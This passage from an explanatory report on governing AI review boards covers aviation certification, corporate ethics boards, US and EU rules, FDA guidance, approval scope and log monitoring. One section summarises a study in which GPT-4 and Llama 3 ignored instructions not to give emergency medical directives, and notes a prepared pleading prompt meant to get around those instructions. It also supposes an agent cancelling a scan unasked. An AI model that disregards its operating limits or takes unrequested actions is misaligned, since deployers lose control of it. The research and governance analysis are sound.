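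### Concealment or confusion?

The official inquiries largely agree on these facts but explain them differently. The House committee emphasised concealment and an FAA that was too close to Boeing. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but its best evidence comes from Boeing's own minutes from June 2013, in which employees planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system. They feared that presenting it as a "new function" would bring "greater certification and training impact".

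The Joint Authorities Technical Review put more weight on fragmented information. Details of MCAS were scattered across several documents and reached separate groups within the FAA, so it was hard for anyone to see the whole system. Boeing said it had told the FAA many times that MCAS had expanded. Both explanations can be true, since a company can more easily play down a change when no reviewer is responsible for the whole system.

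In 2021 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. This is more worrying than finding that they had broken the rules, because it means that better enforcement alone would not have been enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly concluded that, as systems become more complex, an aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe because the regulations' writers did not foresee how its parts would interact.

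### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that can change the flight path without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will respond. The Act also gave the FAA a say in who serves as authorised representatives, prohibited interference with their work, and required airliner manufacturers to adopt safety management systems.

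The FAA lifted its grounding order on the 737 MAX in November 2020, after Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both sensors. A separate panel reviewed the change in the FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020). Senate Commerce Committee investigators concluded that, during the FAA's second review, Boeing had inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An earlier assumption about that reaction time had already proved wrong.

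Later reviews found that the reforms had helped but left gaps. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had made it harder to retaliate against its representatives, but that retaliation was still possible, for example through their pay. As of June 2026 the FAA had yet to complete two of the 14 recommendations that the Department of Transportation's inspector general made in 2021, which were to update the rule on changed designs and to set better procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training. Weaknesses in both areas had played a part in the approval of MCAS.

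In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone survived. The NTSB found that Boeing workers had opened the plug for a repair and left out the four bolts that should have secured it. It blamed Boeing's inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and named ineffective FAA surveillance as a contributing factor. The 2020 Act dealt mostly with how the FAA approves designs, but this mistake occurred while building an aircraft to an approved design. In October 2024 the inspector general concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving Boeing's production problems were ineffective.

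The FAA has since returned some authority to Boeing. It had stopped the company from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and FAA inspectors alternated weeks doing the final checks. Their findings were similar, and in July 2026 the FAA let Boeing resume issuing the certificates for all aircraft of both types (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). Comparing the findings was a sensible test, although Boeing's inspectors presumably knew the agency was watching. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reports that the inspector general began another review of the FAA's oversight of manufacturers that November.

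### Which lessons apply to AI

An AI review board lacks much of what makes aviation review possible. The FAA approves a fixed type design, while users can give a general-purpose model new tasks at any time, and its developer may replace it with a newer version. The FAA also deals with a handful of large makers and can hold up sales worth billions of dollars. By contrast, a hospital is one of a developer's many customers, and the developer can decline to answer its questions.

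Plane crashes are hard to miss, and the public reports on them let every airline learn from one airline's accident. If a faulty AI summary contributes to a wrong dose, the staff may never trace the error to the tool, and usually no outside agency will investigate. Many hospitals have confidential incident reporting, but staff can report only the errors they notice. Courts and benefits agencies often have nothing similar for AI errors.

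AI is easier to review than aircraft in one respect. Fatal crashes are so rare that an aviation regulator must rely heavily on analysis and simulation, but a review board can test a records assistant on a thousand old patient charts and count its mistakes without putting patients at risk.

Three of aviation's lessons still apply, and the one about changes matters even before a tool goes live. Suppose the four-hospital group's digital department, while preparing its application, adds a feature to the records assistant that ranks patients by urgency at shift change. The draft safety assessment still describes a tool that answers questions, where an error might mislead one nurse about one patient. An error in the ranking could leave a deteriorating patient until last. The department should redo the assessment before the board sees it, and the board will need a rule for changes after approval,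 including model updates.

Aviation also separates the people who investigate failures from those who approved the design. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA office reviewed the FAA's certification of MCAS. In its draft report, the office noted gaps in what Boeing had told the FAA but found no breach of the rules, while outside inquiries found serious flaws in the certification process. The benefits agency in the other invented case faces the same problem if the panel that approves its drafting assistant also investigates claimants' complaints about it. The benefits agency is too small to have an independent investigative body like the NTSB, but it could ask an outside auditor to examine serious cases.

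The other lesson is that reviewers need the maker's data. The FAA could have asked Boeing about slow pilot reactions, but it did not know the ten-second result existed. If the vendor of the drafting assistant offers only an average accuracy score, the court administration should ask for the tests behind it, including the failures and any trials of whether users caught errors. It should also have the contract require the vendor to disclose known faults, because it will have much less leverage after signing.

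## Giving the board power to stop a deployment

A review board can stop a deployment only if the people deploying the system must first get the board's approval. IRBs have this power over research by law. Under the Common Rule, an institution's officials may reject a study that the IRB has approved, but they may not approve one that it has rejected. A hospital director who finds the IRB too cautious can still ask the investigator to revise the study and apply again.

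Few AI review boards get their authority from a law like this, so most founders have to create it themselves. Some of the best-known boards at technology companies never had the power to stop a deployment.

### Advice that companies could ignore

In March 2019 Google announced an external council of eight people to advise it on AI ethics. Employees petitioned against the appointment of Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and critics also objected to the head of a drone company. Google closed the council about a week after announcing it, before it had reviewed anything. The dispute was about the council's members rather than its powers, but a board that a company can abolish within days is unlikely to constrain the company.

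Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, had a board with more influence. In 2019 the company followed its advice not to put facial recognition on body cameras. In 2022 a majority of members advised against even a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers. Weeks later, after a school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it would develop such drones for schools, without consulting the board on that plan. Nine of the eleven members resigned, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) recount in *How to design an AI ethics board*. The resignations led Axon to pause the project, which the vote had not done, but members can use that kind of pressure only once. Axon's next council gave feedback on a limited number of products.

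Microsoft reviews sensitive uses internally. Its staff must report any proposed use that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said that Microsoft had refused to sell facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan everyone its officers stopped. The company had concluded that the errors would fall mostly on women and minorities. It agreed to supply a prison, where it expected the use to be more contained. Microsoft's executives keep the final say, and outsiders hear of a refusal only if the company mentions it. But a refusal does take effect, because Microsoft controls the sale.

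### The choices in founding a board

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies that develop AI, but their five design questions also suit a hospital or an agency. The questions cover the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and the resources it needs.

A board could advise on strategy, interpret ethical principles or rule on particular deployments. A hospital's board should probably concentrate on deployments, since members who helped choose a product may be reluctant to reject it. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do so. The board's charter, which sets out its powers, should therefore leave the applicant responsible for testing the tool.

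An external board is a separate organisation that works under contract. The hospital's managers cannot easily dismiss its members, and several small hospitals could share one. But it depends on the hospital for information, and the contract may protect it less than it seems to, because a hospital that ignored the board might owe compensation without having to switch off the tool. Members of an internal board can ask colleagues how a tool behaves on the ward, but one of those colleagues may be their boss. For most hospitals and agencies, an internal board with some outside members is more practical. Its charter should prevent managers from removing a member because of a decision.

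A review board that reports to management gets quick answers and has close contact with the people who run the computer systems. However, those managers may have promised savings from the tool under review. The directors, who oversee management, are under less of that pressure, but they meet less often and may know little about AI. One solution is for the review board to work with managers day to day and for its chair to have the right to take any dispute to the directors.

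There is a reasonable case for boards that only advise, because applicants may talk to an adviser more openly and managers remain clearly responsible for the result. Advice may be enough for a low-risk use, such as a tool that drafts meeting notes. The case for a binding decision is stronger for high-impact uses, because the patients or claimants who bear the risk have no part in the discussion. Voting rules also affect how much power the board has. If the board needs most of its members present and cannot gather them, a project that requires approval has to wait, unless the charter treats 30 days of silence as consent, in which case the project goes ahead.

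A board without a budget can read only what the applicant sends. A budget would let it commission a test or hire a statistician, but managers might cut that money after a decision they dislike. Fixing the funding for several years makes such cuts harder. Meta did this for its Oversight Board, which rules on posts on Facebook and Instagram.

Publishing decisions makes it embarrassing for management to ignore the board and lets other hospitals learn from a refusal. Confidentiality makes vendors more willing to share failed tests and avoids exposing security weaknesses. A board could publish each decision with its main reasons and keep the vendor's data private. Publication matters most for an advisory board, which has few other ways to put pressure on management.

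### What US federal policy requires

The main rules for AI in US federal agencies are in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), usually called M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as a person's civil rights, health or access to government services. A use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision.

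Agencies must follow minimum practices for high-impact uses. They must test the tool before deployment, assess its likely impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also take feedback from users and the public, and give affected people a way to appeal where appropriate. If a use does not meet these requirements, the agency must safely stop it. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply.

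Each large agency must also have an AI governance board. The agency's deputy head chairs it, the chief AI officer is vice-chair, and its members include people responsible for law, privacy and civil rights. But M-25-21 does not give this board a vote on each use of AI. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the impact assessment and writes comments. Another official reads the comments and signs to accept the risk, and can do so even if the reviewer objects.

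Langevin (2026), in *Who Governs Government AI?*, notes that the previous memorandum, from 2024, assigned this review to the chief AI officer or an advisory board. The current memorandum allows any uninvolved person in the agency to do it. The chief AI officer can still declare a use high-impact at any time, but also has a duty to promote AI adoption, which makes it awkward for the officer to refuse a deployment.

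The chief AI officer can also waive a minimum practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably hinder critical operations. The officer must decide personally, put the reasons in writing, report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must publish a summary. A hospital could use these conditions for its own exceptions, since they make a named person answerable for each one.

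Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. Agencies should still apply the practices to these pilots where practicable.

### How agencies have complied

Most of the evidence on compliance comes from the inventories of AI uses that agencies publish. Agencies fill these in themselves, so a safeguard may not work even if its entry is completed, and may exist even if the entry is left blank.

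Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found more than 3,600 uses in the 2025 inventories, of which agencies had labelled 445 high-impact. The inventories lacked some of the required information about safeguards for over 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation.

The deadline prompted some agencies to act. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* covers 28 agencies and reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the required fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and withdrawn four others from deployment. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, although its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security,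 and Health and Human Services were among those that had posted no update.

Other agencies removed the high-impact label, so its requirements no longer applied. The Department of Energy did this for two Microsoft Copilot tools at a national laboratory, and the Environmental Protection Agency did it for a records system. Some of these changes may have been correct, since a general office assistant is not always a principal basis for a decision. But FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports 110 uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, even though they belonged to categories OMB presumes are.

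Agencies also interpret the definition differently. The health department labelled only two of its nearly 450 AI uses high-impact, and neither was in operation at the department, according to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*. One tool it did not label high-impact extracts information about the parents of children whom border officials have separated from their families. The department argued that the tool only pulls data from notices and is not a principal basis for any decision. Yet Veterans Affairs lists "Summarization of Clinical Data" as high-impact (GovExec, 2026), although both tools condense documents for someone else to act on. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, told FedScoop it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. That test would cover more uses, including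 some trivial ones, but its results would be harder to dispute.

Homeland Security updated its inventory in July 2026, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes a licence-plate tool that had been operational since September 2025. The department moved the tool back to pilot status, which can exempt a use from the minimum practices, and deleted the tool's entries on safeguards. It removed the high-impact label from a mobile identity app for travellers without giving a reason, but added the label to an airport screening tool. It also retired a system that had scored immigrants since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond, though it is unclear whether the review rules contributed to that decision.

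In September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the agency was also piloting a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The inspector general thought this use was high-impact, but managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. A month earlier, the Office of Personnel Management had advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026).

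Waivers, by contrast, are rare. FedScoop found only a few, including one in which the Department of Energy waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department didn't need that waiver because it had labelled the tool not high-impact. Waivers are probably rare partly because relabelling is easier. An agency must report a waiver to OMB within 30 days, but has to explain removing a presumed high-impact label only if OMB asks.

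A review board can avoid this problem by deciding for itself which uses are high-impact, rather than leaving that to applicants, who have an interest in the answer.

### What the EU will require of deployers

The EU's AI Act puts duties directly on deployers of systems it classes as high-risk. Deployers must follow the developer's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep its logs. If they have reason to believe it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use. A deployer that changes the purpose of a general-purpose model can also become subject to some of the developer's duties.

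Public bodies, and private ones that provide public services, must also carry out a fundamental-rights impact assessment before first using most of the high-risk systems on the Act's list. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what they will do if something goes wrong. They must send the results to a regulator but do not have to wait for its approval. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a questionnaire meant to make the assessment easier.

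These duties will start later than planned. An amending regulation came into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It moved the start date for listed high-risk uses, such as those in employment and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review (2026). The date for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices was delayed by 12 months, to August 2028. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that the new timetable covers deployers as well as developers. The impact assessment is a deployer duty, so it should apply from December 2027.

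The Act does not require a review board, but a deployer could require its board's approval to complete the assessment. The drafting assistant for judges and benefits officers could well be high-risk in the EU, because the Act's list includes AI that helps courts interpret facts and law and AI that public authorities use to assess benefits claims. The Act exempts narrow or preparatory tasks, so applicants could argue that the assistant only prepares a draft, much as US agencies argue that a tool is not a principal basis for a decision. Until December 2027, a board in Europe will need its own policy to insist on an assessment, although data-protection law already applies.

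### Hospital policy and accreditation

A US hospital's AI board usually gets its authority from the hospital's own policy, which accreditors can encourage the hospital to adopt. In September 2025 the Joint Commission published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance recommends that hospitals set up a formal governance structure, check AI locally for risk and bias, monitor it after deployment, report AI safety events confidentially and keep their directors informed about AI.

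The guidance is voluntary, like the Joint Commission's certification, so a hospital will not lose its accreditation merely for ignoring it. A new review board can use it mainly to persuade directors who hesitate to grant a veto, since they may listen to the body that accredits their hospital. Accreditation would give the board more power if the Joint Commission required AI governance and its inspectors asked to see the board's refusals as well as its policies.

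### Making a refusal take effect

Even a binding decision fails if a department can get the tool some other way. The simplest control is for the finance office to refuse to sign a purchase contract until the board has approved the use. But staff can open a free chatbot without buying anything, and a vendor can add AI to software the hospital already owns. The board therefore also needs the technicians who manage accounts to keep new AI features off by default and turn them on only for approved users.

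Blocking an assistant's data connections is often the most effective way to stop a deployment. If the assistant cannot reach patient records, someone has to copy the text across by hand before it can summarise them. This makes large-scale use much harder, though it does not stop a determined doctor with a personal account.

The directors of the four-hospital group use all of these controls when they set up their review board. The charter adopts the IRB rule, so the chief executive may reject a use that the board has approved but may not approve one that it has refused. The directors can amend the charter, but not to rescue a particular project. Technicians may request the live link between the records assistant and patient data only with a written approval that lists the permitted users and tasks. They must cut the link if the board suspends that approval.

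The board soon finds that the digital department has negotiated a three-year contract for the records assistant, with payments due from the day of signing. If the department signs, the board could still refuse the tool, but every member would know that refusal meant paying for three years of a tool no one could use. The directors tell the department to make the payments conditional on the board's approval and to include a right to end the contract if the board later withdraws approval.

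The drafting assistant poses a different problem because it has two buyers, the benefits agency and the court administration. The agency can order its officers not to use a tool. The court administration cannot tell judges how to decide cases, because they are independent, but it can choose which software gets a court account and access to case files. Brazil's judiciary has a national committee for such questions, while this region has to build its own arrangement. The two bodies create a joint board to share the cost of testing, and each keeps the right to refuse the assistant for its own users. The contract has to allow these separate refusals. Otherwise the agency's refusal could also cancel the judges' tool, and the board would face pressure to approve a high-impact use to save a safer one.

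## Deciding what is approved when a model has no fixed use

Once a board can stop a deployment, it has to define what an approval covers. In most reviews, the applicant states a purpose and the board checks whether the evidence supports that use. Such evidence is always about a particular task, so a board that knows a model summarises charts correctly 98 percent of the time still knows little about whether the model can choose a dose.

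A general-purpose model can have thousands of uses, and users invent new ones after approval, often mid-conversation. The vendor can also replace the model with a version that does better on most tasks but worse on one, or add features, so a tool that only answered questions in March may draft referral letters in June. Unless the approval covers these changes, the board may never hear of them. The FDA has the same problem. In an August 2026 discussion paper, quoted by Digital Health Insights, it wrote that methods developed for "software with bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit generative AI.

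### Four things a board could approve

| What the board approves | What it catches | What it misses | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Faults common to every use, such as losing track of long documents | The data it will reach and the people who will use it | One per version |
| The product | Faults in how the software searches records, shows sources and controls access | Tasks that users invent | One per product, plus major updates |
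| The use case | Tasks that the evidence does not support, or users who could not spot an error | Uses that nobody declares | One per task and user group, possibly hundreds |
| The user's judgment | Facts about a patient that only the person present knows | Errors the user cannot see, and patterns across many users | One per profession, plus training |

Approving the model itself takes the least work but resolves the fewest questions. The FDA is considering a voluntary file in which a developer would describe its model once, so that device makers could refer to that description. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that such a file would not authorise the model for any use. A hospital board could keep a similar file and reuse it whenever a new product runs on the same model.

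With older hospital software, approving the product was almost the same as approving its use, because a tool that predicts readmissions does only one thing. A general-purpose assistant has many possible uses, so approving the product doesn't settle which of them are approved. In *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, Vaidya (2026) reports that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, on the grounds that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The makers are probably best equipped to evaluate the model and most of the product, but not how a particular ward uses it.

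The board could instead trust professionals to decide what to ask the model, as hospitals trust doctors to decide what to look up in a textbook. The evidence that this works is weak so far. *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of doctors working with AI and found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. The model scored 92 percent on its own. In another trial, doctors with training in AI were still misled by the model's wrong advice. AI helped more with narrow tasks. In a Swedish breast-screening trial, it raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per thousand women.

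GPT-4 is an old model and the diagnosis trial used written cases, so these scores may not apply to current AI assistants used on a ward. They are still a good reason not to assume that a medical licence and a training course are enough.

For high-impact uses, the use case is the best unit of approval, because only it ties the evidence to a decision about a patient or claimant. The work is manageable if the board reviews the model and product once and then adds a shorter review for each task.

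### How the FDA handles intended use

In US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease, so two identical programs can differ in legal status. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter note in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (2025) that most language models carry a disclaimer that they are not intended for medical advice, which keeps them outside FDA regulation. But the disclaimer may not always be enough. Martin and Peile argue in *AI in Medicine* (2026) that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for consumers, is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosis from symptoms.

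Congress has excluded some software that helps professionals make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this exclusion:

- The software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works from medical information, such as notes, test results and clinical guidelines.
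- It supports a professional's decision without directing it.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software must meet all four conditions. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Software that advises patients is still a device. Software for urgent decisions is too, because a doctor is unlikely to have time to check it. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the FDA's revised guidance keeps many existing policies and is not a fundamental deregulatory shift.

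The conditions work well for software with a fixed function. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that estimates a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency does not intend to enforce the rules against this tool, but would regulate it if it predicted heart trouble in the next 24 hours. With a chat assistant, a doctor can switch from the first use to the second by adding a few words to a question.

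Weissman and colleagues tested whether instructions could stop a model from giving advice that would make it a regulated medical device. They told GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 not to give specific directives, especially in emergencies, because the FDA had not authorised the models as devices. The researchers then asked for preventive advice, followed by help with a cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, a stroke and an opioid overdose. They ran each of the five scenarios five times per model.

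Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the instructions. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 percent of Llama 3's gave the kind of specific diagnosis or treatment the instructions prohibited. Adding 48 examples from the FDA's guidance did not change the overall rates. The team had also prepared a plea from a desperate intern to get around the instructions, but a plain request was enough in most cases.

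The experiment shows that the models did not stay within the limit in their instructions. It does not show harm, because the advice was clinically appropriate. A model that refused to suggest adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction would have followed its instructions but served the patient worse. Both models are now several generations old, so a board should repeat the test on the assistant it is reviewing, which would take about an afternoon.

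The FDA may eventually judge such products more as hospitals judge doctors. Under the discussion paper's approach, a device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge and safe behaviour, and then be assessed for competence in clinical settings (Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026). The agency would still evaluate the finished product for its intended use. It is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). Hospitals would then use products with less evidence behind them, and their boards would have more to check.

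None of this is policy yet, and formal guidance could take years. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not settle which generative AI functions count as devices. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. For now, a hospital board reviewing a chat assistant should not expect the FDA to have reviewed it first.

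### When the deployer changes the purpose

If an organisation changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk, *Article 25* of the EU's AI Act gives that organisation the duties of the system's provider, the Act's term for the developer. The original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system but must cooperate with the new one.

Suppose the benefits agency in the second invented case were in the EU, bought a chat product meant for office writing, and set it up to assess claims. The agency would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then need a risk-management process, technical documentation and a conformity assessment (a formal check that the system meets the Act's requirements). Few benefits agencies could do this for a model they did not build. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the original developer did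 not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

An organisation might even become a provider by accident. CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of its Copilot assistant to screen job applicants, but an employee somewhere uses it for that anyway. A lawyer quoted in the article calls the rule a potential "massive time bomb" because companies could become providers without realising it. It is unclear how regulators would treat one employee's misuse, but a written list of permitted tasks would at least help the employer show that it had not chosen the new purpose.

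Developers' usage policies also set limits, though they are less useful to a board than they look. OpenAI's October 2025 policy barred tailored medical or legal advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. It also barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, law and essential government services without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required a qualified professional to review such advice before it reached consumers.

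Nearly every user in a hospital is a licensed professional, so a policy like OpenAI's rules out very little there. The policy also does not establish how carefully the professional must check the model's output. For example, a benefits officer who signs forty drafted letters a day is technically providing human review. The board should still read the policy, because a deployer that breaches it could lose access to the tool, but the board also needs to set its own limits.

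### What drug approval can teach a board

A regulator approves a drug for stated indications, meaning particular conditions and patients, but doctors may prescribe it for others. Hospitals have long used drugs in this way, which is called off-label prescribing. It is often good medicine, especially for children, because many drug trials enrol only adults.

A hospital's formulary committee, mostly doctors and pharmacists, decides which drugs the hospital stocks. It can approve a drug for general use or restrict it to certain prescribers or medical uses. For example, it might let any doctor prescribe a common antibiotic but require an infectious-disease specialist's approval for a last-resort one.

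An AI board could borrow this method. It could let any clinician use an assistant to summarise a chart, but let only doctors and pharmacists use it to check medicines. The board would then spend its time on the uses where a mistake could do serious harm.

Research on off-label prescribing suggests that the board should also have users record what they are using the assistant for. In *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events in an Adult Population* (2016), Eguale, Buckeridge and colleagues followed about 46,000 patients in Quebec. Roughly 12 percent of prescriptions were off-label, and the rate of adverse events was 44 percent higher for these than for on-label ones. But the researchers found no clear increase where strong evidence supported the off-label use. They could make this comparison because the doctors' software required a reason for every prescription. An assistant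 could similarly ask users to pick a task before they type, which would take a second and make unexpected uses much easier to find.

The comparison with drugs fails in at least two ways. A drug remains the same molecule from year to year, but a vendor can change a model overnight. A drug prescribed off-label has also passed trials for at least one condition, and doctors know its usual doses and side effects, whereas a chat assistant may have no authorised medical use.

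Off-label prescribing is also easier to notice than a change in how an AI model is used. A doctor who prescribes off-label usually knows it, and a hospital pharmacist usually sees the order. A nurse who asks for a summary and then asks "so could this be sepsis?" may not notice that the task has changed, and no pharmacist reviews the exchange. Restrictions by user and task still make sense for AI, but the board also needs limits on the model version, an expiry date and a way to see what people ask.

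### A draft approval for the hospital assistant

The four-hospital group's board drafts its approval before it sees any test results, so it knows what the tests have to show. It adapts a list from *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* (Ngwu, 2026), which recommends that an approval cover intended and prohibited uses, eligible patients, data, a clinical owner, monitoring and a procedure for updates.

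| Term | Draft approval |
|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | Summarising a chart before a visit; preparing a nursing handoff; comparing medicine lists and pointing out differences. Every fact must link to its source in the chart. |
| Prohibited tasks | Proposing a diagnosis, treatment or dose; ranking patients by urgency; guiding care in an emergency; answering patients directly. |
| Unlisted tasks | Allowed if they only find or restate what is in the chart. Anything that recommends a decision needs a new application. |
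| Users | Doctors, nurses and pharmacists who have completed the training. Only doctors and pharmacists may compare medicine lists. |
| Data | Notes, test results and medicine lists of patients in the user's care. No images, live monitor signals or psychotherapy notes. |
| Actions | Reading the record and displaying text. No orders, messages or changes to the record. |
| Model version | The version tested, with the same settings and instructions. The vendor gives 30 days' notice of changes, and new features stay off. |
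| Owner | A named senior doctor with authority to switch the assistant off. |
| Expiry | Twelve months after the first live use. |

Without the rule on unlisted tasks, the board would have to treat every new request as either forbidden or approved. Under the rule, a doctor can use the assistant to list every scan since 2019 but cannot rely on it to decide which scan to order next.

The digital department's new feature for ranking patients at shift change is on the prohibited list, but the department can apply separately for its approval. The limits on images, signals and emergencies also exclude functions that the FDA would regard as medical devices.

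Because of Weissman and colleagues' results, the board does not rely on instructions to the model to enforce the prohibited list. Technicians can block data, actions and whole features, but they cannot reliably block a question, so for prohibited questions the board relies on training and on logs of what users ask.

The board needs to limit when officers can use the drafting assistant. A benefits officer who decides a claim and then asks for a letter is using the assistant to help with writing, but one who reads the draft letter first may base the decision on its reasons. The joint board's draft approval therefore requires officers to record their decision and main reasons before the software will produce a letter. Because an officer in a hurry could still enter one vague line, the board also asks for a monthly comparison of the recorded reasons with the letters.

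### Finding scope drift in the logs

Scope drift is the spread of an approved tool to tasks, users or data that the board did not review. It rarely begins with someone deciding to break the rules. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, an interview study of trainee family doctors in Germany, participants described using language models to suggest diagnoses they had not thought of, or to check their own. One was happy to be inspired by the model but not persuaded. This use is sensible, but the four-hospital group's approval would not cover it.

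Suppose staff at the four hospitals ask the assistant 40,000 questions a month. Each month the board's staff draw 300 at random and sort them by task. They read the whole conversation each question came from, because the first message is often a harmless request for a summary. If 1 percent of questions are outside the approval, a sample of 300 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

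In the first month the reviewers find six such questions, or 2 percent. In the fourth month they find 33, or 11 percent. The rise is too large to put down to chance, and the new rate suggests about 4,400 such questions across the group. Of the 33, 24 come from one emergency department at night, and most ask for a diagnosis. The reviewers visit and learn that the department has had no senior doctor on site after midnight since the spring, so staff have been asking the assistant instead.

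The board asks the hospital to provide senior cover by phone at once, because reminding the department of the rules would not put a senior doctor on the night shift. It also invites the department to apply for approval of a diagnostic use if it wants one. The board should not treat four months of undetected use as evidence that the use is safe.

Random samples are poor at finding rare misuse. If one question in a thousand is outside the approval, a sample of 300 will include none of these questions about three times in four. A second AI model could sort all 40,000 questions and pass the doubtful ones to a person, who would also check some that the model had cleared. The logs contain patient data, so the board should limit who can read them and tell staff that it samples their questions. In the courts, someone reading the logs could learn how a judge was thinking about an undecided case, so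 the court administration might record only the type of task or have another judge review the text.

An organisation's logs cannot record the use of tools it does not run. A nurse can describe a patient to a chatbot on a personal phone, and a clerk can paste a claim file into a free account. Such use is probably common among lawyers, who have taken up general-purpose AI faster than their firms have.

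Staff can now build tools as well. *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026) reports on a conference where Casey Sansale of the software company Oracle described how AI could help someone build an application in a day. Judy Molenaar, head of information security at the prescription network Surescripts, also spoke there and described telling employees which models they may use, for which purposes and in which environments. Such specific rules are much easier to follow than an instruction to use AI responsibly.

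Network records can show visits to chatbot sites from hospital computers, and an anonymous survey can pick up some of the use on phones. The board will learn more if staff can report their own workarounds without punishment. If a dozen pharmacists have been pasting medicine lists into a private account, the hospital must deal with a privacy breach, but the board has also learned that they need a tool nobody has given them.

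### Agents that act as well as answer

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps and can use other software to do so. Sansale's example was a set of agents that deal with incoming referrals. Josephson points out that the software has different roles when it reads a referral, suggests where to send it, places it in a queue and updates a record. A clerk may notice if an agent suggests the wrong clinic, but if it puts the referral in the wrong queue, the patient may wait weeks before anyone looks.

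A list of permitted tasks is not enough for an agent, because the agent chooses some of its own tasks. An agent told to arrange a patient's discharge might message the pharmacy, book transport and cancel a scan it classifies as unnecessary. The board should therefore approve specific permissions, such as reading a chart or adding an item to a queue, and have technicians block the rest. It should be most cautious about permitting actions that are hard to undo or that nobody checks.

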